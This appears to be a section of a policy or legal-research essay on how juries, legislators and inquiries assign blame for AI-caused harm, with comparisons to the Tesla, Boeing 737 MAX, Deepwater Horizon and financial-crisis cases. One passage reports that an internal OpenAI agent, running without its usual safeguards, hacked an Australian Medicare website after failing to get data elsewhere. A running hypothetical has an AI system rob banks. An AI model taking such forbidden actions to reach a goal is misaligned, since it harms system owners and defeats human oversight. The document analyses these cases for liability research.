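Jurors learn the outcome before they judge whether the developer's decision was reasonable. In principle they should ignore it, because, as Güver and Kneer point out, criminal negligence depends on what the person could know at the time. But Kneer's 2021 experiments found that people consider the same decision, made on the same information, less reasonable if it turns out badly. This was still true after he corrected for hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. So warning jurors about hindsight might not remove the effect, because many people seem to think the outcome affects whether a decision was reasonable.

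Hindsight is a problem for a developer that ran its tests and released a system that then caused a disaster, because the same release would have looked sensible if nothing had happened. It matters less for a developer that skipped tests its own policy required, since jurors can see that this was wrong without knowing the outcome.

Severity also affects judgments about a defendant's state of mind. People are more willing to say that someone caused a harm intentionally when the harm is worse, and Güver and Kneer cite studies in which judges showed the same tendency. After a catastrophe, jurors might be quicker to conclude that the developer knowingly risked people's lives, even if the evidence about what it knew was the same as in a case with a small loss. The experiments involved drug side effects and deleted emails, so they don't show how large this effect would be when thousands of people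 have died.

Developers could also argue that racing is "reasonable" because every developer does it. Jury instructions in some states, such as Texas, describe what an ordinary person would do, while those in others, such as Illinois and Florida, refer to a reasonably careful person. Common practice seems more relevant to the Texas wording, but jurors may see less difference between the two than the wording implies. Kevin Tobia's experiments suggest that people's idea of what is reasonable mixes what is usual with what is right.

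The defendant would be a company, which also matters. In *Business on Trial* (2000), Valerie Hans found that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. She found no support for the common assumption that jurors make companies pay simply because they have money. When a user sues over a chatbot's bad advice, the higher standard hurts the company and the suspicion helps it. In an AI catastrophe, the higher standard would still apply, but jurors would find it hard to suspect people who had never used the system of bringing the harm on themselves.

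### The Tesla verdict

The best real comparison is a Florida case about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility, according to ifeng Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026). The other 67% presumably went to McGee.

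The split fits Awad and Levine's results on drivers who share control with a machine. We can't tell whether the jurors blamed Autopilot itself, or whether Tesla's 33% includes any blame they would have given it. The split also doesn't transfer easily to the running example, because McGee ignored the road while the customer only asked for money. An employee assigned to monitor the system would be a closer parallel to McGee.

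Tesla owed far more than its share of the fault would suggest. Its 33% of the compensation came to about $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages let jurors express how badly they think a company behaved, which percentages can't do, and jurors can award them without changing anyone else's share of the fault. A developer could persuade a jury that others were mostly at fault and still face a very large penalty for racing.

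In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive penalties discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a cap in Florida law. If the court limited the punitive damages to three times the $43 million in compensation, Tesla would still owe about $172 million in total.

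## Whom do policymakers and inquiries hold responsible?

Recent laws mostly stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their AI systems. Official inquiries into earlier disasters have often named commercial pressure as well as the technical failure. But when an AI agent broke into an Australian government website in 2026, officials criticised the agent and the company that made it, and news reports quote none of them blaming competition between AI companies.

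Very few experiments have tested officials, and apparently none has asked them to divide cause or blame between an AI developer and its system. *How Do Politicians Attribute Bureaucratic Responsibility for Performance?* (Nielsen and Moynihan, 2017) comes closest, with an experiment on Danish local politicians. The politicians held a school's head more responsible for its results when they learned that the results were poor, but not when they learned that they were good.

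Experience in office doesn't seem to protect people from common errors of judgment either. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared 440 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens. The politicians were more inclined to stick with a project because they had already invested in it, and more affected by how a choice was worded. That is a reason to expect broken norms to affect officials' causal judgments too, but neither study tested this.

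### Laws about blaming the machine

The laws that legislators have passed are indirect evidence of what they think, since lobbying and compromise also shape a law. Three recent ones deal with blame for AI systems:

- California has barred one specific defence since 1 January 2026, under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm.
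- Colorado's new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Its rules on dividing fault apply only to discrimination cases. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).
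- The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

The table shows what happens when a company tries to reduce its liability by pointing to someone or something else.

| The company points to | California | Colorado | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
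| The AI system's own conduct | Not a defence | Not an excuse | The manufacturer should stay liable |
| Another company or a user | May present evidence of their fault | Developer and the business using the tool share fault according to how much each had | Liability to the victim stays the same |
| The victim's carelessness | May present evidence of it | Counts only where older law already allows it | May reduce liability |

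All three laws make it hard for a company to reduce its responsibility by blaming its AI system, but they differ when someone else did wrong. California and Colorado let that person's wrongdoing reduce the company's responsibility, as it does in ordinary causal judgments, while the EU doesn't.

#### California

California acted against the defence before it had worked for anyone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, cites only a failed attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The California Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), so the idea that a company shouldn't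 avoid responsibility by blaming its machine seems to have had support from both parties.

The law is narrower than it sounds, because the final text explicitly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Two business groups had objected that an early version might exclude such evidence. In the running example, the developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the system robbed the banks on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the robbery and describe in detail what the system did. Jurors who hear that description may still see the developer as less of a cause. The law also doesn't prevent the "blame leakage" that Nguyen and colleagues found among mock jurors.

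Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, argued that harms from AI would get worse as "the AI race becomes more competitive". But the law treats developers the same whether they rushed or took their time.

#### Colorado

Colorado's act comes closest to the way people divide blame when they have only two parties to choose from. It compares the developer with the business that used the tool and leaves out the AI system. It also voids contracts in which one party agrees to cover the other's liability for that other party's discriminatory acts, so a developer can't use its terms of sale to pass its share of the liability to a customer.

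One rule in Colorado's act favours developers more than the public probably would. A developer isn't liable if a business used the tool in a way the developer hadn't intended, advertised or agreed to. Carro and Lagnado's participants still blamed the racing developer heavily when a user ordered an AI system to hack a bank. If Colorado's rule covered hacking, it might clear that developer completely. It probably wouldn't clear the developer in the running example, whose customer used the system for an ordinary purpose.

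#### The European Union

The EU directive makes the question of racing much less important, because victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Running every test might therefore not reduce a developer's liability.

Courts must still presume that a product was defective if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. Breaking an irrelevant rule doesn't trigger the presumption. The law is stricter about relevance than ordinary people were when they rated Mark as more of a cause because his green cap was missing. Breaking the developer's own testing policy wouldn't trigger the presumption either, unless the law also required those tests.

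Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by not looking for defects. This defence would fail in the running example, because the skipped tests would have exposed the problem. The preamble to the full text from the Council of the EU (2024) adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop "unexpected behaviour". If victims show that proving their case is excessively difficult, a likely defect or a likely causal link can be enough. They don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that difficulty.

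The directive would cover only part of the catastrophe. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but a bank can't claim for its own losses. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, although a company racing to sell a system wouldn't qualify for that exemption.

### Australia and the OpenAI agent

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a Medicare statistics website run by another and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The harm was small, and the government said no personal information was involved. Still, as in the running example, a company ran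 a system without its usual protections, and the system chose a forbidden way to reach a harmless goal.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles blamed both the agent and OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes him saying that the agent "scaled the fence" and "wasn't asked to". He also called the breach a warning about technology developed "without safeguards and without guardrails". A media release from the prime minister's office, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), described "a rogue AI agent" that had infiltrated government websites. Officials talked about the agent as a wrongdoer without excusing OpenAI, much as Carro and Lagnado's participants gave high ratings to both the AI system and its developer.

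Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's main complaint was that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September, and then used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The delay can't have caused the break-in, so Albanese was blaming OpenAI for something other than the original harm. Officials may therefore be angrier at a developer that handles an incident badly than its role in causing the incident would explain.

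The government had its own delays to explain. Its staff took about a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Albanese did ask the official inquiry to investigate why security agencies had missed the break-in. But these delays give the government an interest in keeping attention on the company, so its statements about the cause aren't neutral.

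None of the officials quoted in these reports said that competition with other developers had made OpenAI careless. Albanese said he assumed there were commercial reasons for the agent's research into medicine spending, which is a different point. The officials may have avoided the subject because they knew little about OpenAI's internal decisions. The agent was also internal, so there was no early release to criticise.

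The proposed remedies all concern companies. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator, financial penalties, and standards for every developer of the most advanced AI that wants to operate in Australia. The standards would cover security both during development and after release. They would also reduce the advantage of skipping precautions, even if nobody mentioned racing between developers as a reason for them. Bot Mutiny reports that the government has also accepted recommendations that include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Depending on its wording, such an offence could make it a crime for a developer to fail to stop its system, even though the system carried out the break-in.

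### What inquiries said about commercial pressure

Inquiries have more time than ministers at a press conference, and several have examined disasters in which companies were rushing. The three cases below are well known and combined commercial pressure with technical or financial failure, so they don't show how often inquiries cite such pressure in general.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee put production pressure first among five themes in its final report in September 2020. The report linked competition with Airbus's new A320neo to Boeing's efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. The other themes were faulty design assumptions, concealment,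 conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did safety work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and Boeing's influence over that regulator.

This is probably the closest official precedent for an AI developer racing its competitors. The report also found that Boeing had relevant warnings. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, while the safety assessment assumed pilots would take four.

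Other officials blamed different causes. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, argued at a hearing in May 2019 that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including the software's design, maintenance errors and the crew's handling of the emergency. The Justice Department charged Boeing with deceiving regulators, which is easier to define as a crime than rushing. It also prosecuted one of Boeing's technical pilots, who might have looked like a moral crumple zone if a jury had not acquitted him in 2022.

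#### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. The presidential commission reported in January 2011 that BP and its contractors, Transocean and Halliburton, had all made mistakes, and that these mistakes raised doubts about the whole industry's safety culture. It also blamed weak government oversight.

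Officials disagreed about the role of haste in the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The commission's chief counsel said in November 2010 that he had found no case of anyone consciously choosing money over safety. The commission concluded in its final report that many of the risky decisions had saved the companies time and money, whether or not anyone intended this. In 2014, the federal judge Carl Barbier went further and described BP's decisions as driven by the wish to save time and money. He found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the fault, with 30% for Transocean and 3% for Halliburton. After an AI catastrophe, investigators might likewise easily show how much time a racing developer had saved but disagree about whether it knowingly traded safety for speed.

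Opinion polls during the spill mostly asked about BP and the government. Large majorities disapproved of how each had responded, and BP's ratings were worse. These polls measured opinions of the response to the spill, not its cause, but the public debate they reflect was simpler than the commission's account, with much less attention to the contractors and the industry's habits.

#### The financial crisis

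Members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which reported in January 2011, looked at the same evidence and picked different causes for the 2008 crisis. The six Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and blamed failures of regulation, reckless risk-taking and poor management at financial firms, heavy borrowing, and a breakdown in ethics.

Three of the four Republican appointees objected that this list was too broad, because not everything that goes wrong during a crisis helps to cause it. They pointed out that European countries with different regulations had suffered similar crises, and listed ten causes of their own, including a worldwide credit bubble. The fourth, Peter Wallison, argued that there would have been no crisis without government housing policies that had encouraged millions of risky mortgages. This is roughly the but-for test, which other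 factors could also pass.

The commission also heard the excuse that a racing AI developer would use. Charles Prince, a former head of Citigroup, told it that one bank could not withdraw from a risky kind of lending by itself and stay in the business. The majority still held the leaders of financial firms responsible, along with the regulators who had failed to restrain them. If an AI inquiry followed the majority's example, it would treat a race as a reason to blame regulators as well as the developer.

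In an October 2011 Gallup poll, 64% of Americans blamed the federal government more than Wall Street for the country's economic problems, and 30% blamed Wall Street more. When asked about each separately, nearly nine in ten put a great deal or a fair amount of blame on the government, and nearly eight in ten said the same of Wall Street. As in Joo's experiments, the wording of the question made a large difference. The public's view looks much like the majority report when the questions are separate, but closer to Wallison's dissent when people have to choose. The poll is only a rough guide to whom people blamed for the crash itself, because it asked about the weak economy three years later.

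Inquiries may name pressures and regulators partly because their job usually includes recommending changes. Harding and colleagues' theory that speakers name the cause most useful to their listener would predict this. Congress can change how regulators certify aircraft, as it did in December 2020, but it can't go back and redesign a particular piece of software.

### Party loyalty and officials' jobs

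The financial crisis commission split exactly along party lines, though this may only reflect different economic views its members already held. Experiments on the public show more directly that party loyalty affects blame.

Malhotra and Kuo (2008), in *Attributing Blame*, asked Americans to rank seven officials by how much each was to blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Some participants learned the officials' parties, some their jobs, and some both. Learning the parties led people to put more blame on officials from the other side, while learning the jobs led to more principled judgments based on each official's responsibilities. News reports after an AI catastrophe might therefore reduce the partisan divide if they explain who had the power to stop the release, but might widen it if they mainly identify politicians by party.

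People who agree about a harm may still disagree about who caused it. In *Bias Will Find a Way* (2015), Martin Bisgaard studied British voters during the financial crisis. As the economy got clearly worse, supporters of the governing party came to accept the decline, but they became less willing to hold the government responsible. People could also agree that an AI system had caused terrible damage and still disagree about whether politicians had encouraged the AI race. This study concerns blame for politicians, and party loyalty may matter less when people judge a company that neither party identifies with.

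Public blame also affects what officials do before a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though the paper estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. If voters treat AI the same way, politicians would gain little by slowing an AI race that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and much more by punishing a developer after a catastrophe.
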